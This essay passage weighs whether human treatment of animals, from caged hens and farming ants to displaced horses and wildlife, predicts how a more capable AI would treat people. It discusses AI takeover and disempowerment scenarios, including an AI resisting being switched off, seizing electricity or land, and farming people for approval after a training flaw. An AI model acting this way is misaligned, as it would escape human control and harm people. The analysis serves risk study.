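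Recent sales of plant-based food fit a mixture of causes. Worldwide retail sales of plant-based meat and seafood tripled from $2.2 billion in 2015 to $6.6 billion in 2025, or about 80 cents per person, according to *2026 State of the Industry report* (Battle, Carter and colleagues, 2026). These figures are not adjusted for inflation, and the report was written for the Good Food Institute, a non-profit that promotes these products. American sales fell by 10 per cent in 2025, to $1 billion, according to AgFunderNews' *US alt-meat slump continues, but plant protein gains traction in beverages*. In France, Germany, Italy and Spain, people bought more plant-based food than the year before, which Dairy News 7x7's *Lower Prices Drive Plant-Based Growth in Europe* attributes to more competitive prices.

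The evidence doesn't settle how much of the demand for meat comes from taste, custom or price. This may not matter for premise 2, because all three are facts about the people who buy the meat, and predicting how much chicken people will eat doesn't require knowing how intelligent chickens are.

### Two cents an egg

The conditions on farms have a different cause. *Effects of housing system on the costs of commercial egg production* (Matthews and Sumner, 2014) compares three ways of keeping hens at one commercial farm, over two flocks. *Comparative evaluation of three egg production systems* (Zhao, Shepherd and colleagues, 2015) describes the buildings. The conventional house had room for 200,000 hens, six to a cage, with 516 square centimetres each, less than a sheet of office paper. The enriched colony had larger cages with some furnishings. In the aviary, the hens could walk about.

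Eggs cost 13 per cent more to produce in the enriched colony than in the conventional cages, and 36 per cent more in the aviary, according to the trade publication Poultry Health Today. The aviary needed more feed, labour and capital, and its young hens cost more to buy. WATTAgNet, another trade publication, puts the difference between aviary and cage at 24 cents a dozen, or two cents an egg.

Few shoppers would notice an extra two cents an egg. But if each hen lays about 290 eggs a year, a farmer with 200,000 hens pays over $1.1 million more a year for the aviary. When supermarkets buy from whoever charges least, a farmer who switches alone loses either that money or the contract, even if she likes hens and her competitors don't dislike them.

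A hen has no bargaining power, which is the ability to obtain better treatment by offering or withholding something the other party wants. A farm worker has some because he can leave, but a hen cannot pay for better treatment or lay eggs for another farmer. She does lay fewer eggs when she is ill, so the farmer has a reason to protect her health as long as doing so is profitable.

The study covered one farm, and the project's own report called the results a "snapshot in time". The study also doesn't show how much 24 cents improves the hens' welfare. Researchers on the same project measured physical signs of stress in the hens and found no clear difference between the three systems, though such measurements don't record what a caged bird is unable to do. The costs do show that competition pushes farms toward the cheaper systems.

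Premise 2 is better supported here than it was for demand. The capability gap helps explain why the hen has no bargaining power. The rest of the mechanism requires only that sellers compete on price, and neither condition is unique to humans.

### Farming by ants

Ants started farming tens of millions of years before humans did. *Dry habitats were crucibles of domestication in the evolution of agriculture* dates the first ants that grew fungus for food to between 57 and 61 million years ago. Termites began farming fungus independently, and ambrosia beetles, which grow fungus in tunnels in wood, may have done so as many as ten times, according to *Oligocene Termite Nests with In Situ Fungus Gardens*.

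Some ants keep livestock. The yellow meadow ant tends aphids, small insects that suck sap from roots, inside its nest and drinks the sugary honeydew they excrete. Ivens, Kronauer and colleagues (2012), in *Ants farm subterranean aphids mostly in single clone groups*, dug samples from ant mounds along seven kilometres of salt marsh on a Dutch island and identified the aphids by their DNA. Nearly all the chambers held a single species, and most held a single aphid. The ants appear to eat most of the young and keep a few adults for honeydew, much as dairy farmers slaughter calves and keep the cows. The aphids have evolved an organ that holds the honeydew ready for the ants, which aphids that live without ants don't have.

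Ants farm aphids without having worked out how, and an ant is not much cleverer than an aphid, so a species can farm another without a large capability gap. All of these insects eat what they raise, but that is limited evidence that farming follows from appetite, because it is partly a matter of definition. Ivens and colleagues define cultivation as a relationship in which one partner promotes the growth of another that it consumes, so a species that raised another without eating it would not count as a farmer in their literature.

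The history of fungus-growing ants is better evidence that nutrition drives farming. *Reciprocal genomic evolution in the ant–fungus agricultural symbiosis* traces how they came to depend on their crop. The ants lost the ability to make arginine, an amino acid they now get from the fungus, and after that they probably couldn't have given up farming.

The aphids are uncrowded, with about one adult to each litre of soil, and Ivens and colleagues suggest that this keeps each aphid's yield of honeydew as high as possible. Ant colonies that get more food from their aphids leave more descendants, so natural selection takes the place of competition between farmers. Selection has produced roomy quarters for aphids, while price competition has produced cramped ones for hens, in each case because that was the more efficient way to produce food. The comparison rests on an inference from the number of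 aphids found in the soil, since nobody watched the ants manage them.

### What an AI might want people for

An AI has no evolved tastes and needs no protein, so it lacks the demand that led people to build chicken farms and the customs that grew up around that demand. People also keep animals for fur, medical research and company, and an AI might want something from human bodies other than food. Whatever it wanted, farming people would make sense only if that took fewer resources than getting it any other way.

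Energy is the most famous reason suggested for an AI to farm humans, thanks to *The Matrix*, a 1999 film in which machines keep people in pods as a power supply. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers on the debate about superhuman AI, Eden (2016) dismisses the plot in a footnote, saying that a human body generates only as much electricity as a potato and costs a lot more to farm.

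Body heat looks more promising than the body's electricity, but it fails as well. An adult who eats 2,400 kilocalories a day takes in about 10 million joules, which spread over 24 hours is 116 watts. Nearly all of it leaves the body as heat. Turning heat into electricity depends on the difference in temperature between the source and its surroundings, and the difference between a body at 37°C and a room at 20°C is small. Thermodynamics caps the yield of even a perfect engine at:

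1 − (293 / 310) ≈ 0.055

Both temperatures are measured from absolute zero. The cap is 5.5 per cent of 116 watts, or about 6 watts. A power station that burned the same food at 40 per cent efficiency would produce about 46 watts, and nobody would need to be housed.

People look even worse as a source of electricity once the land needed to grow their food is counted. Suppose a field receives an average of 200 watts of sunlight per square metre and its crop stores 1 per cent of that as food, a generous assumption. Feeding one person then takes 58 square metres. Solar panels that convert 20 per cent of the light would produce about 2,300 watts of electricity on the same plot, more than 350 times what the person could supply.

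Labour is the serious candidate for a reason an AI might farm people, because people have enslaved each other for it throughout history. Muscle power is no longer worth much. A fit worker can sustain about 75 watts over an eight-hour day, or 0.6 kilowatt-hours, and an electric motor can do the same work with less than ten cents' worth of electricity. Employers now pay mostly for manual skill and judgement. An AI that could plan anything but had too few robots might find people the cheapest source of skilled manual labour, and machines still depend on people for power and chips, as Soares and Hinton both point out. An AI that gained control over people before it could replace their work would have a real reason to use them.

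An AI's need for human labor would probably weaken as robots improved, as people's need for horses did when engines took over the horses' work. People would also have some bargaining power while an AI needed their labor. Slaves had less bargaining power than free workers, but even they could work slowly or run away, and skilled work is hard to force out of anyone.

A stranger possibility is that an AI short of electricity might see human brains as efficient computers. A brain runs on about 20 watts, while a single chip of the kind used to train AI may draw several hundred. But a brain takes some twenty years to grow and educate, and nobody can copy it. An AI that understood brains well enough to use them this way could probably also build chips that worked on the same principles.

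Information about people is different, because only people can supply it. Today's AI systems learn from human writing, and a future one might want to keep studying humans, perhaps to persuade them more effectively or perhaps from something like curiosity. Much of that would not require captivity, since people already give away enormous amounts of data and behave more naturally when they feel free. Experiments are more worrying. Scientists use mice largely as stand-ins for humans, but an AI interested in humans could experiment on people directly. If it wanted to test a drug or a theory of the mind, it might find no substitute as good, unless it could simulate a person accurately. It wouldn't need billions of subjects, though, because it would learn less from each additional one, which is partly why laboratories use far fewer animals than farms do.

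An AI itself has no use for human organs. It might seek them for a human who needed a transplant, but then the demand would come from the patient.

### Whether a better source would close the farm

A more general argument that an AI wouldn't farm people doesn't require examining each thing it might want from them. Farmed animals suffer because of how farmers get the meat, not because anyone wants the suffering. As technology improves, somebody will find a way to make the meat without the animal. An AI able to hold humanity captive would be very good at technology, so it should soon find a more efficient source of whatever it was taking from people. It would then have no reason to keep farming them, but its captives might not be any safer, since it would have no reason to keep them alive either.

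Humans still farm animals even though they already have substitutes. People could get their protein from beans, and the best plant-based chicken fillet does about as well as chicken in blind tests. Better technology won't necessarily end farming, because it also makes farming cheaper. Automation and a better knowledge of biology would lower the cost of both growing meat from cells and raising chickens. If both became very cheap, many people would prefer the animal. Established industries can also get help from the law. Battle and colleagues report that European Union policymakers agreed in March 2026 to ban the word "meat" and 31 related terms for plant-based and other substitutes.

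The reply works for humans because many of them want real meat. Someone who wants a real steak for Christmas doesn't regard a perfect imitation as the same thing, even if he couldn't tell them apart. Demand for energy or labour is different, because a machine that needs electricity has no reason to prefer a body to a solar panel as the source. The argument from better technology is therefore much stronger when applied to an AI with these demands than to people who eat meat.

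An AI would have more reason to farm people if it wanted something that only people could provide. Developers train today's chatbots partly by rewarding answers that people rate highly. Suppose a more powerful system ended up valuing approval from real humans as an end in itself. It would then want people roughly as a steak lover wants beef, and a solar panel would be no substitute. It would want many approving people, but would have no particular interest in whether their lives were good in other ways. The easiest way to get that approval might be to keep a very large number of people in small rooms and raise them to approve of everything.

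This scenario is the closest equivalent to a chicken farm for humans that an AI's own motives could plausibly produce, and it depends on a narrow kind of mistake in training. A system that valued the record of approval could fake the record, while one that valued people's wellbeing would have a reason to treat them well. Only a system that valued something between the two would fill the rooms with people, and nobody knows how likely that is.

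### An AI that works for meat eaters

An AI may also act for people who want meat. If a farming company uses AI to run its sheds, the demand for chicken does not change, and an AI that faithfully did what its owners and their customers wanted would keep the sheds open. The OECD describes early examples. Some farms use AI with cameras and sensors to watch for disease and adjust feeding, and meat plants use it to grade carcasses and guide cutting robots. In trials on sheep, the robots succeeded in 85 to 92 per cent of attempts. Humans still handle hygiene and difficult decisions. Soffes cites a documentary's claim that AI already does the feeding and slaughter on some farms, which goes further than the OECD's account.

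An AI's owners could also use it to exploit other people. Some humans want servants, cheap labour or a kidney, and a capable AI could help them get these from people who would otherwise refuse. Oppressors usually need guards and clerks who will cooperate, and the AI would remove that obstacle. But this would be humans exploiting humans, so the way rich people have treated poor people, or masters their slaves, would be a better guide to the danger than the way humans have treated farm animals.

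The motive to cut costs carries over from farming to AI. In an AI-run economy, firms that compete on price would have the same reason as an egg farmer to save two cents at the expense of those who can neither pay for better treatment nor leave. People who had lost their wages and had nothing else to offer could be in that position. For instance, a company paid a fixed sum per head to house them would profit from smaller rooms and cheaper food, whether its manager was a person or a machine. But somebody would still have to want those people housed. An AI wouldn't want this out of an appetite for human bodies, so animal farming gives little support to the prediction that AI would breed and farm people for itself.

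## Animals harmed without being wanted: horses, wildlife and ants

An AI could do people a great deal of harm without wanting their bodies or their work. Soares expects machines to kill people as a side effect of doing other things. Testing that forecast means looking at animals that people harmed without wanting anything from them, or after they stopped wanting it. Americans once needed millions of horses and later stopped needing them. Many wild animals lost their homes to people who only wanted the land, and most people who kill ants just want them out of the kitchen.

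### Horses after the tractor

According to government counts, American farms had about 26 million horses and mules in the late 1910s and about 3 million by 1960, a fall of nearly 90 per cent. Cars and trucks took over their transport work, and tractors took over the ploughing. Horses had to be fed every day, while engines used fuel only when running. At the peak, farmers used roughly a quarter of the country's cropland to grow feed for horses and mules. This was displacement, since the animals were eating the produce of land that their owners could put to better use.

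The economist Wassily Leontief warned in the 1980s that machines might replace human workers as they had replaced horses. Other people take comfort from the horses that are still around. Yudkowsky and Soares answer them in *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say the horse population fell by more than 80 per cent from a peak around 1910, and they point out that a similar loss among humans would be the worst thing in history. They also think that engines never replaced everything people wanted from a horse, and that even fewer horses would have survived if somebody had invented an artificial one that was cheaper, more affectionate and more fun to ride.

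Yudkowsky and Soares write that a few of the surviving horses were still useful and the rest belonged to people who happened to love horses. Humans would likewise survive a superintelligent AI only if they stayed useful to it or it cared about them. Yudkowsky and Soares think humans couldn't stay useful, because an AI could always rearrange the same matter and energy into something more efficient. They also don't expect an AI built in a race to care about humans even a little.

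An economist might object that someone who is worse at everything can still be useful, because of comparative advantage. Suppose a machine can make either 100 circuit boards or 50 chairs in a day, and a person can make either one board or two chairs. The machine could make two boards in the time it takes to make a chair, while the person could make only half a board. If the person makes two chairs and trades each for a board, the person ends the day with two boards instead of one, and the machine's owner gets each chair for one board instead of two.

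Comparative advantage means that a person's work would still be worth something, but not necessarily as much as the resources needed to support the person. If the land and energy that support the person for a day could run machines that make ten more boards, an AI that controlled the land would do better to stop feeding the person. Similarly, a working horse's ploughing still had some value in 1950, but less than its feed.

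The fall in horse numbers may suggest more killing than there was. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a "massive upsurge in death", and owners did send many horses to slaughter, some of them to become dog food. But few horses live much beyond 25, and the fall took about forty years, so farmers could have caused it just by breeding fewer foals. Human populations can also shrink without killing, and some are shrinking now because people have few children. But people make that choice for themselves, while owners make it for their horses.

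Horse numbers have also partly recovered. Americans now keep around seven million, mostly for riding and sport. That is more than twice as many as in 1960 but only about a quarter of the number that farms and cities once needed.

### The land under wild animals

Ecologists often compare groups of animals by total weight, or biomass, because a head count treats a mouse and an elephant alike. *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (Our World in Data, 2025) puts livestock and pets at 59 per cent of the weight of all mammals, humans at 36 per cent and wild mammals at 5 per cent. Its figures come from *The global biomass of wild mammals* (Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues, 2023), which estimates that livestock weigh about 630 million tonnes, humans about 390 million and wild land mammals about 20 million. Livestock outweigh wild land mammals about 30 to 1, according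 to the Weizmann Institute of Science, where the research team is based. The world's dogs together weigh about as much as its wild land mammals.

The estimate of wild animals' total weight is disputed. Critics using a different method estimated 55 million tonnes for 158 species alone. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) object in *Reply to Santini et al* that about 85 per cent of that weight comes from ten species, and that the method implies far more animals than specialists believe exist. Even if the critics are right, livestock weigh more than ten times as much.

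According to *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as humans and their domesticated mammals combined. Since then, the weight of wild mammals has more than halved, while the combined weight of humans and domesticated mammals has grown to about 1,100 million tonnes.

Most of the wild mammal biomass lost since 1850 was lost at sea. Our World in Data puts wild land mammals at about 50 million tonnes in 1850, which leaves about 150 million for whales, seals and other marine mammals. Marine mammals have since lost about 70 per cent of their biomass, or roughly 105 million tonnes, while land mammals have lost about 30 million. Whalers killed whales because they wanted their oil and meat, so roughly three quarters of the total loss is weak evidence of what happens to animals that nobody wants.

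Evidence about land animals fits displacement better. *The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss* (Jaureguiberry, Titeux and colleagues, 2022) draws on 163 studies, from more than 45,000 searched, that compared at least two of five causes of biodiversity loss, such as hunting, pollution and climate change. On land, changes in land use were the largest cause, clearly ahead of the direct exploitation of wild species through hunting, logging and trade. In the oceans, direct exploitation was the largest. Across all environments, the difference between these two causes was too small to be sure which was larger.

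The ranking doesn't show what share of the losses each cause accounts for. *LIFE*, a paper about mapping extinction risk, gives the closest figures. Citing the Red List of threatened species, it reports that agriculture threatens 70 per cent of land vertebrate species and logging threatens 46 per cent. The figures add up to more than 100 per cent because a species can face both threats.

In October 2026 the conservation group WWF reported that monitored populations of wild vertebrates had shrunk by an average of 73 per cent between 1970 and 2022. This doesn't mean there are 73 per cent fewer animals, according to Scripps News' *Wildlife populations have shrunk 73% since 1970* (2026). If one population falls from 100 animals to 4 while another stays at 1,000, the geometric average of the two changes is a fall of 80 per cent, although only 96 of the 1,100 animals have gone. About half of the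 monitored populations are stable or growing. The average fall for land populations is 69 per cent, according to The Indian Express' *Average 73% decline in wildlife population sizes between 1970 and 2022* (2026). WWF names food production as the main cause of the declines.

Wild animals show that a stronger species can ruin a weaker one without wanting anything from it. But the people who cleared the animals' land wanted something, often meat. *Livestock–wildlife interactions* reports that livestock production occupies over a quarter of the world's land. An AI wouldn't need pasture, so to harm humans this way it would have to want something else that takes up as much room. Electricity is the obvious candidate.

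Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts. At 40 watts of electricity per square metre of solar panel, an AI-run economy that used this much would need about 500,000 square kilometres of panels. That is about the size of Spain, or a third of one per cent of the world's land, and the panels could go in a desert. If demand grew by 3 per cent a year, it would increase a hundredfold in about 156 years, and the panels would then cover a third of the world's land. At 30 per cent a year, this would take about 18 years.

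Displacement on the scale that wild animals have suffered therefore depends on the AI's demand continuing to grow and on the AI not finding a better place for its panels, such as space. The history of wildlife can't settle whether almost any goal would push an AI to keep acquiring resources, which is a question about instrumental goals.

### A million ants for five dollars a day

When someone suggests that a powerful AI would trade with humans instead of killing them, a common answer is that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, takes the answer literally and asks why humans don't. She thinks people assume that ants have nothing worth buying, or that humans could take whatever ants do have.

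Ants could do many things that people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, chasing other insects off crops, looking for smoke or rot inside walls, and delivering glue to cracks that no hand can reach. They could also leave a house so that its owner doesn't have to poison them. People can get hardly any of this by force, since killing ants yields little more than their dirt.

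Grace then estimates the ants' wages. An ant eats about 2 milligrams of food a day, so a million ants eat 2 kilograms, which costs about $3 if they accept sugar. Ants that gather food usually collect more than they eat, so she raises the offer to $5. To estimate how much work that would buy, she assumes that a colony of meat ants strips the carcass of a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot, a small marsupial, in three weeks, or about 70 grams a day. She guesses that a small cafeteria drops less than 50 grams of crumbs a day, so the colony could keep its floor clean for about $5 a day.

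Grace gives a rate of $35 an hour for light cleaning in the United States, so $5 buys less than nine minutes of a human cleaner's time. Ants would have at most a small advantage over a human at cleaning the cafeteria. But Grace picked the cafeteria as one of the jobs where ants have the least advantage, and a human cleaner who had to get inside a pipe would cost much more.

Grace thinks the deal fails because people can't tell ants what needs doing or that payment will follow. Ants may also lack the concepts to understand the offer, or the memory to keep a promise made five minutes ago. This barrier wouldn't exist between AI and humans, because AI can talk to people. Grace thinks trade needs very few shared ideas, so she isn't persuaded by the objection that a superintelligence would have thoughts no human could follow. With ants, being able to say "Go over there and we won't kill you" would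 be enough for a useful bargain.

People kill many ants because they can't warn the ants. A builder who could ask a colony to move before pouring concrete would lose nothing by asking. An AI could warn people with very little effort, so it would cause fewer deaths of this kind unless it didn't care enough to make that effort, or people had nowhere else to go.

Grace concedes that humans could one day be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to humans. Ants can do many things that people can't, whereas AI may eventually do everything that people can. She doesn't think this has to happen as soon as AI becomes powerful, and she expects that people might keep a range of niche jobs for a while. She also considers the objection that being unable to communicate is just another way of being useless. She replies that even an unskilled creature can be worth dealing with if it can agree to get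 out of the way.

Readers replied that animals that do understand people don't get good terms either. A dog can learn dozens of commands and may earn its trainer a lot of money in films, but it gets only treats and petting in return. Its owner decides where it lives, whether it breeds and when a vet puts it down. Most owners are kind, but the dog depends on that kindness for a good life, and in many places people shoot or poison strays. When a type of animal won't cooperate, people have usually bred a more cooperative one instead of offering better terms.

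Other readers doubted that language was the main barrier. An ant that understood the word "clean" still couldn't clean up after a party, because it couldn't tell rubbish from a guest's handbag. An AI might find people similarly hard to instruct. It might also refuse to hire them because a few would try to sabotage it, and guarding against them would take more effort than their work was worth.

Grace has shown that ants are a poor model for humans as trading partners, and people who use the comparison should probably drop the line about trade. But her claim that force can't replace payment is less convincing. Slave owners shared a language with their slaves and used it mostly to give orders. Communication makes trade possible, but the stronger party has a reason to pay only if the weaker one can refuse.

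### Being useful and being able to refuse

Being useful to someone is different from having bargaining power over them.

| Weaker party | Useful to the stronger party? | Bargaining power? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broiler chickens (raised for meat) | Very | None | Tens of billions a year, bred to grow fast and killed at about six weeks |
| Horses after the car and tractor | Much less than before | None | Numbers fell by nearly 90 per cent, and many of the survivors were animals that people liked |
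| Wild animals | Mostly not, though people hunt and fish for some | None | Many lost their land |
| Pet dogs | As company | Very little | Mostly good lives, at their owners' discretion |
| Workers with unions or votes | Yes | Yes | Better pay, shorter hours and public services in many countries |
| Retired people in democracies | Little paid work | Votes, savings and legal rights | Pensions and health care |

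Chickens have been a success by numbers alone. Domestic poultry make up about 71 per cent of the weight of all birds, according to Our World in Data, although estimates of the weight of wild birds differ almost fivefold. But chickens are so numerous because they are useful to people, and that is also why they live so badly. Dogs, whose owners like them, do best of the animals in the table.

Retired people are the most encouraging case for humans facing AI, because they do well even though employers have little use for them. They can vote, and the law protects what they own. But the people who pay for their pensions are often their children, and they expect to grow old themselves. An AI would have neither reason to be generous.

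### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humans could lose control of their future without any AI rebelling. They observe that economies, governments and cultures mostly give people roughly what they want. People steer these institutions deliberately by voting, striking and boycotting companies, but Kulveit and colleagues think the institutions' dependence on human work does more to keep them serving people. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

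Anyone in a rich country can buy a cup of coffee because growers, shippers and baristas expect to earn money from supplying it. Customers can pay for it mainly because they work too. Workers receive about 60 per cent of American national income, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent of the economy. If AI did the work, the money would go to whoever owned the AI, or to the AI itself, and producers would have less and less reason to supply what ordinary people want.

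Governments similarly depend on people. They need taxpayers to fund them and officials to run them, and even a dictator needs guards. A ruler who mistreats the population too badly risks losing the army, because its soldiers come from that population and can refuse to shoot. States invested in schools and extended political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. An AI-run state with automated police could collect taxes from AI companies and suppress a protest before it began.

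Culture had a safeguard too, because an ideology that destroyed its believers usually died out with them. If AI systems wrote and spread the ideas, an ideology could harm its human followers much more and still survive.

None of this requires anyone to want it. A company that had people check every decision would lose business to one that didn't, and a country that kept humans in charge of its defence might fear falling behind a rival. In the milder version that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay comfortable but lose influence. In the severe version, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until they can't afford to live. Even if every sale was legal, people who couldn't afford food would be in much the same position as orangutans whose forest has been cleared.

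Kulveit and colleagues warn that the obvious remedy, taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, would move the problem to the relationship between citizens and their government. Governments that depend on citizens' taxes have to keep citizens productive and willing to cooperate. If citizens depended on government payments instead, the government would have the leverage. Kulveit and colleagues compare people who can't follow a fast, AI-driven economy to "cattle in an industrial farm", which live inside systems they neither understand nor influence. Harari uses a cow to illustrate the same ignorance, but Kulveit and colleagues also describe how it could come about.

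Their main real-world evidence is the rentier state, a country whose government lives on income such as oil revenue and so needs its citizens less. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, relies on the same comparison but overstates it by claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Many Saudi and Omani citizens live comfortably on public jobs and subsidies but have little say in politics, which resembles the milder version of the forecast. Norway also earns a great deal from oil, yet its government still answers to voters. It was already a democracy when companies found the oil, and Norwegians still work and pay high taxes. A democracy with an economy run by AI would no longer depend on its citizens' work and taxes, so Norway can't show whether democracy alone would be enough to keep a government accountable.

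Chickens complicate the argument that institutions look after those they need, because the poultry industry depends on chickens and still treats them badly. Being needed hasn't always protected people either. The Black Death killed a third or more of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, which made the survivors' labour more valuable. Wages rose in England, but over the following centuries landlords in much of eastern Europe responded to the shortage of workers by tying peasants to the land.

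Bargaining power protects the weaker party. Most of the examples in *Gradual Disempowerment* fit this explanation better than the idea that being needed is enough, since they involve workers who strike, soldiers who refuse orders and taxpayers who stop cooperating. Replacing need with bargaining power weakens the argument's account of the past but not its forecast, because people whose work nobody needed would gain nothing by withholding it.

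### People who can see it coming

Horses could not organise against the tractor, but people can organise against a technology that threatens them. Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks that Kulveit and colleagues underrate this sort of difference. In their account, he argues in *Why do we need social singularity?*, every feedback makes the problem worse, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He thinks history shows people interpreting new technologies, forming movements and sometimes changing course. He cites the military historian Alex Roland, who says that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

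Jedlička also argues that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If enough customers believe their bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Expecting powerful AI could likewise set off political conflict before the AI arrives, and he calls such a break in social life a social singularity. The outcome could be better or worse than a gradual slide, but he thinks this possibility makes any single forecast unlikely to come true.

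Jedlička is probably right that a forecast without strikes, elections or riots leaves out a lot. But Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, arguing that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and that people who resisted the pressure to automate would lose out to people who didn't. The two sides differ mainly over timing. In the past, people who resisted a technology were still needed as workers, soldiers and taxpayers, which gave their protests force. Jedlička's examples are therefore a good guide only for as long as people have that leverage.

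Other recent papers focus on what happens if people act too late. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how people could keep their votes while real power moved to automated systems. Public debate would come to look slow and inefficient, so governments would hand more decisions to AI. People would lose the skills to judge those decisions, and then the ability to challenge them, until nobody could reverse the change. Every step is plausible, but the conclusion needs all of them. If there were five independent steps, each with an 80 per cent chance, the chance of all five happening would be about 33 per cent.

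*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is more cautious. It accepts that people could keep formal authority after losing real influence, but adds that dependence on AI doesn't necessarily lead to disempowerment. The loss of control becomes permanent only if people also lose any realistic way of regaining it. A government that let AI run its tax office but kept staff who could take over again would depend on AI without being disempowered.

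Unlike chickens and horses, humans would enter an AI-run economy owning property, with rights that courts enforce and, in many cases, a vote. These protections might not last once nobody needed human work. Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments have seized property and revoked rights within a few years, even though those governments still needed people to carry out the orders.

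## Whether the comparison gives machines human motives

Premise 3 is that a more capable AI would have motives that lead it to act on a capability gap as humans do. Many people reject this as anthropomorphism, which means attributing human feelings or motives to something without evidence that it has them. Whether they are right depends on which motives shape how people treat animals, and how people came to have those motives.

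An AI can "want" an outcome in the thin sense that it reliably acts to bring it about. We can say that a chess program wants to win in this sense without assuming that it enjoys winning.

### Six motives and their origins

At least six motives shape how people treat animals, and evolution probably had a hand in all of them.

| Motive | What it does to animals | Where it probably came from |
|---|---|---|
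| Appetite | People farm chickens and catch fish | Ancestors who liked rich food ate better and left more children |
| Status | People wear fur and hang trophy heads on the wall | High rank brought primates food and mates |
| Disgust | People poison rats and cockroaches | Avoiding rotten food and carriers of disease |
| Affection | Dogs sleep on sofas | Care for helpless infants |
| In-group loyalty | A human's small wish outranks a pig's life | Rivalry between groups, which favoured loyal members |
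| Wish to avoid guilt | Some people give up meat, and others avoid looking into slaughterhouses | Life in groups that punished members who wronged each other |

The evolutionary explanations of appetite and disgust are fairly safe, because eating well and avoiding infection have obvious advantages. The explanation of guilt is much more speculative. Culture also matters a good deal. Evolution may have given people the capacity for disgust, but Europeans learned from their culture to eat pigs and to find eating dogs disgusting.

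Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, reports that Hinton traces in-group loyalty to millions of years of competition between warring bands of chimps, which rewarded loyalty to one's own band and nastiness towards the others.

Affection mostly benefits animals, and guilt sometimes does. A machine with none of these six motives would lack the human reasons for sparing animals as well as those for harming them.

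### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker (2015) argues in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* that intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and that "being smart is not the same as wanting something." He attributes despots and serial killers to natural selection, which shaped "testosterone-sensitive circuits in a certain species of primate". He adds that an engineer who builds a machine to drive a car or predict an epidemic has no need to make it seek a mate or avoid rotting meat.

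Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks, makes the same case in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article he wrote with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal survive but don't give it a drive to dominate. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, but AI never went through it, so they think its intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. They add that intelligence and dominance often don't go together. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males, who are presumably no more intelligent, fight over mates.

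The objection that the comparison gives machines human motives is a good answer to anyone who expects AI to want to rule for its own sake. But a chicken farmer wants to sell chickens to people who want to eat them, and has no particular wish to dominate the birds. To apply to farming, the objection has to cover appetite as well as domination, and it easily does. It is weaker against displacement, because a company can clear a forest for oil palms without feeling anything about the orangutans.

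Pinker's premise that intelligence doesn't supply goals also implies that it doesn't supply kindness. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to spread concern about advanced AI, starts from almost the same premise, that nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any final goal. Eden, surveying the debate in 2016, found that careful writers on the risk expected harm from indifference and dismissed as anthropomorphic the idea that machines would spontaneously become hostile. The two sides largely agree that AI won't hate people, but disagree about whether it would need to hate them to harm them.

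### Resources help with almost any aim

The reply to Pinker and LeCun relies on instrumental goals, which are things sought because they help with other goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the idea in 2008, and Bostrom developed it. In outline:

1. An AI that plans well has a large aim, such as curing a disease or making a company richer.
2. Electricity, computers and money help with that aim, as they would with almost any other.
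3. Staying switched on helps too, since a system that isn't running cures nothing.
4. A good planner will notice this and seek resources and safety, even if nobody gave it those goals.
5. People use the same land and electricity, and they can switch the system off.
6. Unless the AI gives enough weight to people's welfare, it will push them aside when doing so serves the aim.

None of this requires hunger, pride or hatred. Neglect is enough.

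Hinton makes a similar argument in an interview described in Ma (2026), *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. He imagines an AI given the task of reducing carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent one might decide to get rid of people, while a really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they would have a better world to live in. Hinton doesn't find this very reassuring, because he says of today's systems, "Their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them." An AI could know what people meant without caring about it. He also thinks that an AI much smarter than humans would often take control simply because that was the way to get things done.

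The essay *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans*, a response to a remark by LeCun, adds that even animals often seek dominance as a means to an end, such as the largest share of food or the best mates. If so, Pinker and LeCun are mistaken to treat it as mainly a quirk of primate psychology. A male elephant can fight a rival for a mate without also wanting power for its own sake.

### What the reply owes to animals

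The argument from instrumental goals may well be right, but none of its six steps depends on how humans treat animals. Anyone who defends premise 3 this way has replaced the comparison with a different argument, in which animals are only illustrations.

The history of wildlife gives the argument some support. People have cleared forests for many purposes, and the animals lost their homes whatever the purpose. But evolution probably also gave people a direct liking for land and possessions, because ancestors who gathered more of them raised more children. It is hard to tell how much of the clearing came from this liking, which would not carry over to an AI, and how much came from planning that any capable mind would do.

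The argument also depends on what kind of goal the AI has. Suppose an AI has an order for 1,000 chairs and a 99.9 per cent chance of filling it with the machines it has. It could try to seize a nearby town's electricity, but if it failed, people would switch it off and there would be no chairs. If it cared only about filling the order, the attempt would help only if its chance of success were above 99.9 per cent, even if success guaranteed the order. Now suppose it wants as many chairs as possible and the town's electricity would let it make ten times as many. The attempt would then produce more chairs on average if its chance of success were above 10 per cent.

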